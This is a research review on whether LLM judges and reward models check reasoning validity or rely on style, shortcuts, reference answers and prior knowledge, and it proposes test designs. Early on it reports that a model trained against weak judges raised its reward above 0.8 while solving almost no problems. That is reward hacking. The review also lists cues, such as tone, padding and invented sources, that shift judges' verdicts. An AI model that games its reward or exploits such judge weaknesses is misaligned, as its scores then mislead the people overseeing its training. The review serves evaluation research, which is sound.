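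The added faults are more informative, because those solutions still read well. The Qwen judge lowered its scores by about 0.8 on average for false assumptions and changed numbers, which a judge that detected only fluency would not have done. The Skywork judge behaved more like a fluency detector, though even its scores fell by 0.45 when the numbers no longer matched. When Tiwari and colleagues trained another model with scores from either the Qwen judge or the smaller Skywork judge as its reward, the scores rose above 0.8 while the model still solved almost none of the problems, so those two judges have serious weaknesses.

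None of the rewordings changed the method of solution, so they also can't show whether a judge accepts valid reasoning that looks unusual. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) describes a test of this that inserts correct but roundabout steps into algebra solutions. A solution might add an unnecessary term to both sides of an equation, or square both sides and then check each candidate answer in the original equation. A judge that relied only on resemblance to tidy solutions would mark these steps as errors.

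### Learning the dataset instead of the argument

A similar problem occurs in argument mining, the automatic detection of arguments in essays, debates and other human writing. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, collected 17 datasets in which people had marked each sentence as an argument or not. They trained four small language models of an older type, such as BERT, on each dataset in turn and tested them on all 17. These models classify text but don't generate it.

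When tested on the dataset they had trained on, the best models averaged an F1 score of 0.79, where guessing would give about 0.5. On other datasets, 97% of results were below 0.79 and 62% were below 0.65. Each dataset covers particular topics, such as vaccination, gun control or computer graphics, and the sentences marked as arguments use different vocabulary from the rest. A model could therefore score well by learning which words tend to appear in arguments about vaccination.

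To test this, Feger and colleagues removed punctuation and words such as "because", "therefore" and "the", which cut about half of each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily", which loses much of what made the original an argument. Yet on the datasets the models had trained on, the best score fell by only 0.07 on average. On unfamiliar datasets, three of the models scored almost the same as before, but this is weaker evidence because their scores there were already close to guessing and had little room to fall.

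On one dataset, models took the opposite shortcut and relied on words that connect reasons to conclusions. Its makers had labelled sentences as arguments if they contained one of five expressions, including "so", "if" and "but". Models scored up to 0.96 on this dataset, but only between 0.51 and 0.59 without those words. They had learned the labelling rule, and after training on this dataset they never scored above 0.63 on any other.

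The failures come partly from differing definitions of an argument, as well as from shortcuts. Some datasets count any claim as an argument while others require evidence or a conclusion, so a model that had perfectly learned one definition would score worse under another. The same could happen to a judge that moves from mathematics to law. Training on 16 datasets and testing on the one left out gave average scores of 0.63 to 0.66, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 after training on a single dataset. A fourth model, which its developers had prepared to recognise reasoning across topics, transferred best. Its scores also fell the most when the connecting words were removed, as one would expect if it relied on them.

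### What has changed in the judges of 2026

Xu and Tiwari tested small, specialised judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran the same tests on general models from 2024 and 2026, which they prompted to compare two answers and explain their verdict. For each change, the table shows how many verdicts in 100 it reversed, beyond the number that changed when a judge got the same prompt twice. The last row instead shows how often the verdict stayed the same when it should have changed.

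| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Worse answer padded | 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Better answer padded | 7 | 4 | 19 | 14 | 13 |
| Invented source added to better answer | 7 | 14 | 29 | 31 | 35 |
| One answer given an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 38 | 29 | 31 |
| Better answer's reasoning broken | 35 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 10 |

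Newer judges hardly react to the order of the answers, and padding no longer helps a bad answer. Across 541,000 judgments, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) similarly found almost no preference for wordiness in any of 21 judges, but many of them still had a strong position bias. It also found that a judge's rank among the 21 could shift by up to 14 places from one test to another, so a good result on one test is a poor predictor of the result on another.

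Other features of presentation still matter a great deal, and mostly count against an answer. When Lukassen and colleagues gave the better answer a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, GPT-6.1 Sol chose it 77 percentage points less often. Giving the worse answer such a tone made little difference, because it was already losing. Both answers in these pairs were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so this doesn't quite show style overruling validity. The prompt also asked about qualities such as helpfulness and creativity, not just accuracy, so a judge could reasonably prefer the answer without the emotional tone. The invented sources are also a doubtful test, since some were absurd (one answer about birds leaving the nest quoted Nelson Mandela) and a careful reader might distrust an answer that cites them.

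The last row is weaker evidence of good judging than it looks, because the broken solutions were also absurd in style. One found the price of a magazine by dividing by "the number of unicorn horns in a fairy's tale", which a judge could reject on tone alone. But GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to the toy-vehicle solution with its invented laws, which was just as empty but sounded serious.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight recent discriminative judges. All eight were sensitive to the order of the answers, reversing between 8 and 24 verdicts in 100. Two of them were built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also tested as a generative judge. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, these two reversed 26 and 27 verdicts, while Qwen3.8-27B itself reversed 6. Turning a model into a discriminative judge can therefore make it rely more on a cue, though the comparison doesn't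 show whether the extra training or the lack of a written explanation is responsible.

The clearest evidence that recent judges miss changes in meaning comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested whether judges can tell when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They made small edits to claims. Some edits changed only the format, word order or tone. Others widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, or made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". Three people confirmed which edits made a claim stronger. Seven judges, mostly small or inexpensive models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that strengthened the claim.

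Part of this gap comes from the method. Chen and colleagues set each judge's threshold so that at least 90% of the harmless edits did not change its verdict. A lower threshold would have caught more real changes but raised more false alarms. Still, the best of the seven judges, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the real changes. All seven detected edits that widened a claim more often than edits that made it more certain, and they detected the deletion of a hedge such as "may" only 21% of the time. A medical or legal argument can depend on the word "may", but proofs seldom contain it, so training on mathematics would give a judge little practice at detecting its removal.

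## Does a judge check the argument or solve the problem itself?

A judge can also do well in a new subject by answering the question itself, like the imaginary judge that graded blood-group solutions from memory. Such a judge accepts any solution that reaches the answer it expects, however bad the argument. Suppose the reason a solution gives for 51 not being prime is that no number ending in 1 is prime. The judge works out that 51 is 3 × 17 and accepts the solution because the answer is right, although the same argument would rule out 11, which is prime. The judge also rejects sound arguments from unfamiliar premises. Suppose a question states that landlords in a certain town must give 90 days' notice, and a solution concludes that 60 days is too short. A judge that goes by the 30 days it remembers from elsewhere will treat 60 days as enough and mark the solution wrong.

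### Signs of solving in the written checks

Generative judges sometimes solve the problem in their written checks. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, prompted open reasoning models to mark each step of solutions to olympiad-level problems. Some outputs contained no usable verdict, sometimes because the model had tried to solve the problem from scratch. The researchers suspect that this habit comes from the models' original training. They trained the models further on 1,000 written checks that agreed with the human step labels in PRM800K, which made them much more accurate judges. Prompted judges may therefore solve problems again partly because they have not been trained to check solutions.

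In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models write solutions and judge each other's, on mathematics, college-level knowledge questions and reasoning in ordinary language. The judges tended to write their own solution for comparison. On hard problems, their own solutions were often wrong, which led them to reject correct ones. In 39.1% of wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution. A language model identified these mistakes, so the figure is approximate.

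Another result from the same study suggests that judges do more than compare a solution's answer with their own. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If it had only compared answers, the two rates should have been similar. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models' solutions more often contain obvious faults such as contradictions, while stronger models carry an early mistake through consistently. The judge was apparently responding to the reasoning in the solutions. But Qwen3-32B's mistakes may also have been ones the judge would have made, in which case comparing answers would not have revealed them.

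### Marking questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the same judges marked answers to questions they could and could not answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. Experts then marked 1,200 answers from six language models. Five of the six also served as judges, so the experts' marks showed which questions each judge could answer.

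The table shows how well four of the judges agreed with the experts about which of two answers was correct. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For example, if chance agreement is 50%, a judge that agrees with the experts 75% of the time has a kappa of 0.5.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
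|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

All four judges did far worse on questions they could not answer. For GPT-4o, most of the difficulty came from not knowing the answer rather than from the questions being harder to mark, since seeing an expert's answer raised its agreement on them from 0.30 to 0.83. The labelling model for VersaPRM had a similar problem. It rejected nearly all sound solutions when Zeng and colleagues removed the correct answers and the definitions of good and bad steps.

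The expert's answer may have helped only because it gave the judges something to compare with. GPT-4o's above-chance result of 0.30 is better evidence that judges can check an argument without solving the problem. It could sometimes pick the correct answer to a question it had got wrong, although it may have done so by solving the question on a second attempt.

Zhou and colleagues compared models and found that better solvers were generally better judges, with a correlation above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, better solvers were hardly better judges, and judging accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. These correlations are weaker evidence than the results for a single judge, because a more capable model tends to be better at everything.

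### When the reference answer is wrong

A judge that has a reference answer may still grade by its own answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with false ones. They asked judges to grade strictly by the reference and gave them two answers to each question, one that matched the false reference and one that was true. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with true references to 49.8% when the false reference was a random answer from another question. Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but a version trained to reason at length fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 hardly changed, from 97.6% to 95.3%.

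A judge that ignored the reference would score zero in this test, because it would accept the true answer and reject the one that matched the false reference. A judge that rejected both answers would score 50%. GPT-4o's result is close to that, and Lee and colleagues found that judges often rejected answers that matched the false reference. When the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own mistaken belief, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. So the judges could follow the instructions, but often didn't when the reference contradicted what they knew.

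More believable references had more influence. When the false answer was plausible, GPT-4o followed the reference 77.1% of the time. In the study of finance questions, the judges' agreement with experts on questions GPT-4o could answer was 0.46 with no reference and fell to 0.21 when the reference was an expert's answer edited to contain a mistake. But Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges recognise that a reference was wrong, overrule it and mark the answer correctly.

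A judge that overrules a reference answer is at fault only if the reference is right, and we can no longer safely assume that for the strongest models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. They blamed the question or its official answer in 86 cases, the grading program in four and the model in eight. Without the 86 faulty questions, the model's average score rose from 47% to 79%. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, the strongest AI agents were also accurate at concrete calculations.

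A judge built on such a model could mark a lot of physics work correctly just by solving the problems itself. It would often be more reliable than the answer key, but its accuracy would be little evidence that it could detect a bad argument for a right answer.

### Belief bias in language models

Language models show the same belief bias as people. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), earlier studies found this bias in syllogisms, in the card problem with letters and numbers, and in arguments built from "if", "and" and "or". *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms. The table shows the accuracy of seven of them.

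| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0% | 82.5% | 12.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 99.6% | 92.1% | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 |

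The average difference across the 14 models was 10.8 points. The most biased model, Llama 3.2 3B, came close to the 54-point difference among students in the third experiment by Evans and colleagues. The best models of 2025 showed almost no difference. Size doesn't explain this, since GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Training to reason at length doesn't explain it either, since Qwen3-Next also had that training.

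But a syllogism has only two premises, and a model that judges nearly all syllogisms correctly could still judge a long, hard-to-check argument by how believable its conclusion is. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) classified models' errors in quantum field theory and found that a related mistake persists. The stronger models usually applied the right physics but sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question called for. These models were solving problems rather than judging solutions. But a judge that made the same mistake when first solving the problem would reject a correct solution to an unusual version of a textbook question, as the judge of the landlord's notice did.

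### Proofs have no final answer to compare

A judge of proofs can't succeed by comparing final answers. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians mark 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems and locate the errors. The researchers then asked models to judge the same proofs and checked whether the models' reasons for each verdict agreed with the mathematicians' analysis.

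| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections, so scoring only its verdicts would have overstated how well it followed the arguments. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs, but its reasons for rejecting the others were nearly always right. Newer models have since outperformed all four models.

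Kong and colleagues compared how well 11 models wrote and judged proofs on 31 problems, counting GPT-5.5 twice because it ran at two effort settings. Proof-writing ability correlated at 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs for the right reasons, but at −0.49 with accepting valid ones. Its correlation with a combined score for both was only 0.21. With 11 models, a correlation must be stronger than roughly 0.6 to be statistically significant, so only the first one is. Models that can write a proof seem better at finding faults in other proofs, but they may also object too much. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the full test, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example in treating a conventional omission as an error.

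Training can partly separate judging from solving. The same team took a 35-billion-parameter model that could prove only 27% of the undergraduate problems, compared with 64.5% for GPT-5.5, and trained it on experts' analyses of proofs. After training, the model judged 94 new proofs better than GPT-5.5, with a combined score of 82.1 against 70.6. It had the advantage of checking each proof eight times and accepting it only if it passed every check, but it still scored 79.1 with a single check. However, its training included other proofs of problems from the same collection, so it may have learned those problems as well as how to judge.

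Being able to do the mathematics can also make a judge too lenient. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, describe a proof that left out some of the cases it needed to cover. GPT-OSS-120B supplied the missing justification itself and accepted the proof. The researchers then wrote a prompt that tells the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. They tried this and 11 other specialised prompts on 140 flawed proofs, and for all but three proofs, at least one prompt led the model to the error. The model could evidently find these errors but didn't always do so.

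A reference solution helps less with proofs than with questions that have a definite answer. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 14 models gave marks out of seven to 48 solutions to US olympiad problems, many with errors the researchers had inserted. Two human experts agreed at 0.76 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The best model reached 0.53 without a reference solution or marking scheme. Providing both added only 0.06 on average, and no model reached 0.70 with them. Some smaller models did worse because they failed to follow the reference solution. A proof can differ from the reference and still be right, or copy most of it and omit the essential step, so the judge still has to work through the argument.

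### When checking is easier than solving

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding one. Filling in a Sudoku grid may take many attempts, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models' accuracy as judges was high relative to their accuracy as solvers on Sudoku and similar logic puzzles, and also on two sets of mathematics problems. Their relative accuracy as judges was lower on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where the obvious way to check the result is to do the multiplication again. A judge that knows the shortcut can instead test whether A times B equals C by choosing a random vector x and comparing A(Bx) with Cx.

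Checking an answer can be harder than producing one, even in theory. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that if a question has only one right answer, anyone who can solve it can also check an answer, by solving it and comparing. If there are many right answers, producing one can be easier than checking. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving one an extra link, but it can be much harder to tell whether two large networks someone else drew differ in structure. Essays and legal arguments may be similar, since a writer can choose an argument that is easy to defend, while a judge has to assess whatever the writer chose.

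*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives some evidence that checking is easier than solving in advanced mathematics. Three models judged their own solutions step by step, and they consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. This evidence is limited because, if 70% of a model's steps are right, a judge that accepts every step will already judge 70% of them correctly.

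Small models also come closer to large ones at judging than one might expect. On olympiad proofs, Naik and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B and 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, weighting valid and invalid proofs equally. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open models agreed with pass or fail marks as well as frontier models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost. So a judge probably doesn't have to be as good at mathematics as the model it judges, though it needs to know a lot of it.

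### Can anyone judge without knowing the subject?

Human experts rely on their knowledge too. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) notes that physicists often have to work through a long solution themselves before they can spot an error in it. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, 48 mathematicians and computer scientists each graded only problems from fields in which they had published. Their instructions were to give full marks to any complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference solution. An expert who does this uses knowledge of the subject to follow the argument, so solving the problem first is a fault only if the judge doesn't go on to check the argument.

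Outside formal logic, arguments leave out most of their premises. Suppose a solution says that a patient takes warfarin and therefore shouldn't take ibuprofen. The step is acceptable because both drugs raise the risk of bleeding, but a doctor writing for other doctors wouldn't say so. A judge with no medical knowledge can't tell this step from one that names a harmless drug instead of ibuprofen. It could still notice if the solution later recommended ibuprofen, or made a tenfold error in converting the units of a dose. A judge that doesn't know the subject can therefore find some faults, but it can't safely conclude that there are none.

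One remedy is to write the missing knowledge down. If the question states that both drugs raise the risk of bleeding, checking the step takes little more than logic. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) did something similar with business case studies. A model turned the instructor's solution into a list of points, and a judge awarded marks for each. The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.54 with those of human graders, close to the level of agreement among the graders themselves. The results were worse in law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's public-procurement appeal board, and a model's marks for the written judgments differed substantially from those of human examiners. The examiners found serious errors of logic in judgments that were fluent and professionally written. The models in that study are now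 old, which may partly explain the worse result, but the business judge also had the advantage of a list based on an instructor's solution.

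## How can one test what a judge has learned?

A judge that checks arguments can get the same score as one that prefers polished writing or one that relies on remembered answers, as happened with the three imaginary judges of blood-group solutions. A test can tell them apart only if it includes cases where judging by validity, style or prior knowledge would lead to different verdicts, and ordinary test sets contain few of these.

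Research on shortcut learning deals with the same problem. A shortcut is a pattern that lets a model do well on a dataset without the ability the dataset is meant to test. In the SNLI dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI's examples of sentences that do follow. A model can learn to answer "no" whenever one of these words appears, and this will raise its score on a test set from the same source.

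### Fix the claim

The claim that a judge generalises is too vague to test. A better claim would be that training on mathematics made the judge better at telling valid from invalid arguments in contract law than a copy trained on shuffled marks. Researchers should also decide in advance how large a gain counts as transfer and how small a gain counts as none. Otherwise, they could interpret a one-point gain as either.

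*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such bounds in advance and also checks the test itself. A null test compares two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference to find. A positive control is a case with a known effect, which for a judge could be a solution containing the error 7 × 8 = 54. If the test shows a difference in the null case, or no reaction from the judge to the arithmetic error, the test is probably faulty.

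The claim also has to specify the judge exactly. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge as a trained model together with its prompt template, marking instructions, method of generating text, program for reading the verdict and the software that runs it all, so changing any of these makes a new judge. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), varying the prompt's level of detail changed judges' leniency by 18.1% on average but their accuracy by only 0.4%. If researchers used one prompt for mathematics and another for law, they could mistake the effect of a more lenient prompt for a difference in the judge's ability.

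### Choose domains by stated differences

Zeng and colleagues found that judges trained on mathematics helped much less in law. But law involves both less calculation and more outside knowledge than mathematics, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. Four domains can separate them:

| | Little outside knowledge | Much outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Much calculation | School algebra | Drug dosages |
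| Little calculation | Seating puzzles | Contract law |

If a judge trained on algebra does well on dosages and badly on seating puzzles, it has probably learned to check calculations. The opposite result would suggest that it can check an argument but lacks medical knowledge. The same model should first write the solutions in all four domains, with the same layout, so that only the subject changes. A second set of solutions, written by another model, can then show whether the judge depends on the writer's style.

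A single domain also contains several kinds of task. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) notes that calculation tasks have a common structure across domains, since they all apply a defined procedure to inputs, while fact retrieval varies most. A judge trained in other domains might therefore check dosage arithmetic well but misjudge which drugs interact, and a single score for medicine would hide the difference.

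### Keep the structure and change the content

Even well-chosen domains may differ in how hard the errors are to find. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the judge arguments with the same structure but different subjects.

Suppose a question states that every multiple of 6 is even. A solution that says "48 is even, so it is a multiple of 6" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. Now suppose a legal question states that every enforceable contract to sell land is in writing. A solution that says "Ben's contract to sell land is in writing, so it is enforceable" makes the same mistake. If a judge catches the mistake about 48 but misses the one about Ben, it can perform the check in arithmetic but hasn't generalised it to law.

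*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) does this on a larger scale, with 30 structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written out in 20 subjects. Fixed rules produce 503 false conclusions without a language model. Most negate the true conclusion. Others turn "some" into "all", or swap roles, as in changing "the landlord warned the tenant" to "the tenant warned the landlord". Swapping roles keeps the same words, so a judge can't detect it from vocabulary.

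Matching real problems is harder. For *IsoSci* (2026), a language model rates pairs of science problems on whether they need the same reasoning, need different knowledge, are equally difficult and contain all the necessary information. *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026) notes that people may solve the same physics problem in different ways, so researchers usually settle for pairs that require the same core principles. Experts and novices may also disagree about which problems are alike. Bassok and Holyoak's physics students didn't see that a growing tree was like an accelerating car, and the test should detect, among other things, when a judge misses such a likeness.

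Within each domain, every valid solution also needs a nearly identical invalid one. Gardner and colleagues call a test item and its slightly edited versions a contrast set. They made contrast sets for ten existing datasets, usually by editing an item just enough to change the right answer, such as by changing "two dogs" to "three dogs" in a description of a photograph. The table shows the models' results on three of these datasets. In the last column, a set counts as correct only if the model got the original and every edited version right.

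| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage, often with arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Statements about two photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |

Scoring whole sets is useful for judges too. If a judge doesn't detect the fault in an invalid solution, it gives both solutions in the pair the same verdict, so it is right about half the solutions but none of the pairs. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right.

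The edited items might have been harder than the originals, so Gardner and colleagues answered some themselves, with different people answering and editing. On four datasets, their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points. The 6.8-point fall was on a dataset where the model's score fell by 15.1 points, so greater difficulty may explain some of the model's drop but probably not most of it. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take about 17 to 50 hours, and legal arguments and proofs would take longer.

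### Cross validity with style

Inserting a fault into a valid solution shows whether a judge responds to validity. To compare this with the judge's response to style, researchers need four versions of each solution: valid and polished, valid and plain, invalid and polished, and invalid and plain. Here is a hypothetical judge's acceptance rate for each.

| | Polished | Plain | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
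| Valid | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Invalid | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| Effect of validity | 45 points | 55 points | |

On average, validity raises the judge's acceptance by 50 points and polish raises it by 25.

Its accuracy depends on how often the two go together. The judge is right about 90% of the valid polished solutions and 85% of the invalid plain ones, so where polish agrees with validity its accuracy is 87.5%. It is right about only 70% of the valid plain solutions and 55% of the invalid polished ones, an average of 62.5%. If half the solutions of each style-matching type are valid, its overall accuracy is:

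| How often polish agrees with validity | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of cases | 0.8 × 87.5 + 0.2 × 62.5 | 82.5% |
| 50% (the balanced set) | 0.5 × 87.5 + 0.5 × 62.5 | 75% |
| 20% | 0.2 × 87.5 + 0.8 × 62.5 | 67.5% |

If mathematics solutions resembled the top row and law solutions the bottom row, the judge's accuracy would fall by 15 points from mathematics to law, even though it checked arguments equally well in both. Accuracy can also make one judge seem better than another at checking arguments when it isn't. On the first set, this judge would score 82.5% and a second judge that ignores polish and gets 75% right in every cell would score lower, although both respond equally strongly to validity.

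The 10-point difference between the two effects of validity is weak evidence that polish makes faults harder to notice, because percentage points are a poor scale near 0% and 100%. Validity multiplies the odds of acceptance by nearly the same factor for polished solutions (11) as for plain ones (13). Looking at a judge's scores as well as its verdicts can help show whether a cue weakens its checking. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, separate changes that inflate scores from changes that make scores a worse guide to correctness. If inflation raises all scores equally, it harms a filter with a fixed threshold but not best-of-N.

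The balanced set should also contain equal numbers of valid and invalid solutions. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), process reward models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because their training data contains many more right steps than wrong ones. A test with the same imbalance would overstate the accuracy of judges that make this error.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a published test of this kind. It pairs right and wrong responses to the same prompt, each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct response explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the response wrong but only lowered its score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the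 "paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong response raised its score to 4.66.

The table shows how often three of the nearly 40 models tested preferred the right response. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Right response has the richer style | Same style | Wrong response has the richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
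| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, but in mathematics it chose the right response only 28.4% of the time when the wrong one had the richer style. SOLAR did best in the last column, but its first column suggests that it prefers plain, short responses rather than being resistant to style. These models are old, but RM-Bench is still in use, for example in *RightDiff* (2026). Its mathematics responses are labelled right or wrong by their final answers, so it tests style against correctness, not against the validity of the reasoning.

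### Add baselines that cannot check the argument

A judge's score is hard to interpret without the scores of simpler methods. If the judge chooses among solutions, it should at least beat a majority vote. Researchers should also compare it with its untrained backbone and with the active control (the copy trained on shuffled marks).

A classifier given only length and layout shows how accurate a judge could be using surface cues alone. Suppose it learns to accept polished solutions and reject plain ones. It scores 80% on the set where polish agrees with validity in 80% of cases, only 2.5 points below the judge's 82.5%. On the balanced set it scores 50%, 25 points below the judge. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) includes such a classifier, and also rewords every response to test whether judges keep their preferences.

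If the surface classifier scores well, the test contains a shortcut, but the judge may not use it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes using altered examples to test whether a model given the full input relies on such a shortcut. The crossed design does this for judges by changing the cue and keeping the argument the same.

A low score for the classifier also doesn't prove that a test is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show this by adding a code word to each sentence in SNLI's pairs. The two words reveal the answer only when read together, so a model that sees one sentence can't use the code, while a model that sees both can get every answer right without understanding the sentences.

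They also found a natural example. A model that saw only the second sentence of each SNLI pair was right 70.1% of the time, and adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. The noun "camera", for example, helped the model classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction of the first sentence, presumably because people in front of cameras tend to smile. A judge might similarly use clues that depend on both the question and the solution, such as accepting solutions that repeat many of the question's words. A classifier that sees only the solution could not detect this pattern.

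### Leave whole domains out of training

To test transfer to law, researchers have to keep all law solutions out of the judge's training, not just the ones in the test. VersaPRM didn't meet this condition because it was trained on all 14 of its test subjects. With the four domains above, researchers could train on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each had been left out once.

Researchers should also leave some argument structures out of training. A judge trained on the arguments about 45 and 48 may recognise the same patterns in the arguments about Ann's and Ben's contracts without being able to check an unfamiliar kind of argument. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* trains on 29 structures and tests on the thirtieth, leaving out each structure in turn. Testing familiar and new structures in both familiar and new domains would show whether the judge has trouble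 with the subject, the kind of argument or only the combination.

The backbone's pretraining data will still have included text about law, and the effect of that text is hard to remove, so the comparisons with the untrained backbone and the shuffled-marks copy matter here too.

### Report gains as a share of headroom

Suppose a majority vote gets 60% of mathematics questions right, and 80% of the questions have at least one right solution among the samples. A judge that reaches 70% has gained 10 of the 20 available points. In law, the vote gets 36%, a perfect choice would get 46%, and the judge reaches 39%. The general formula is:

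share of headroom = (judge's score − baseline) ÷ (best possible score − baseline).

The shares are 50% in mathematics and 30% in law. The drop looks much larger in the raw gains, which are 10 points and 3 points. As with the transfer ratio, a small denominator makes the share unstable, so researchers should report the raw gains too.

Multiple-choice questions can greatly exaggerate the headroom. A model guessing at random among ten options would have an 81% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 tries (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). The measured headroom would then be large even though none of the 16 solutions contained a good argument. Researchers can avoid this by counting a question as winnable only if at least one solution is both correct and sound. If checking soundness would take too much work, they could use the score of a judge trained on the target domain as a practical ceiling.

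### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what to expect from a judge that fits just one of the three explanations.

| Test | Judge checks validity | Judge uses surface cues | Judge uses prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a fault but keep the answer and style | Accepts less often | No change | No change |
| Make a valid solution plainer | No change | Accepts less often | No change |
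| Change a stated rule so that valid reasoning gives an unfamiliar answer | No change | No change | Accepts less often |
| Move the same structure to a new domain, with all facts stated | Still finds faults | Succeeds only if style still goes with validity | Succeeds only if it knows the answers |
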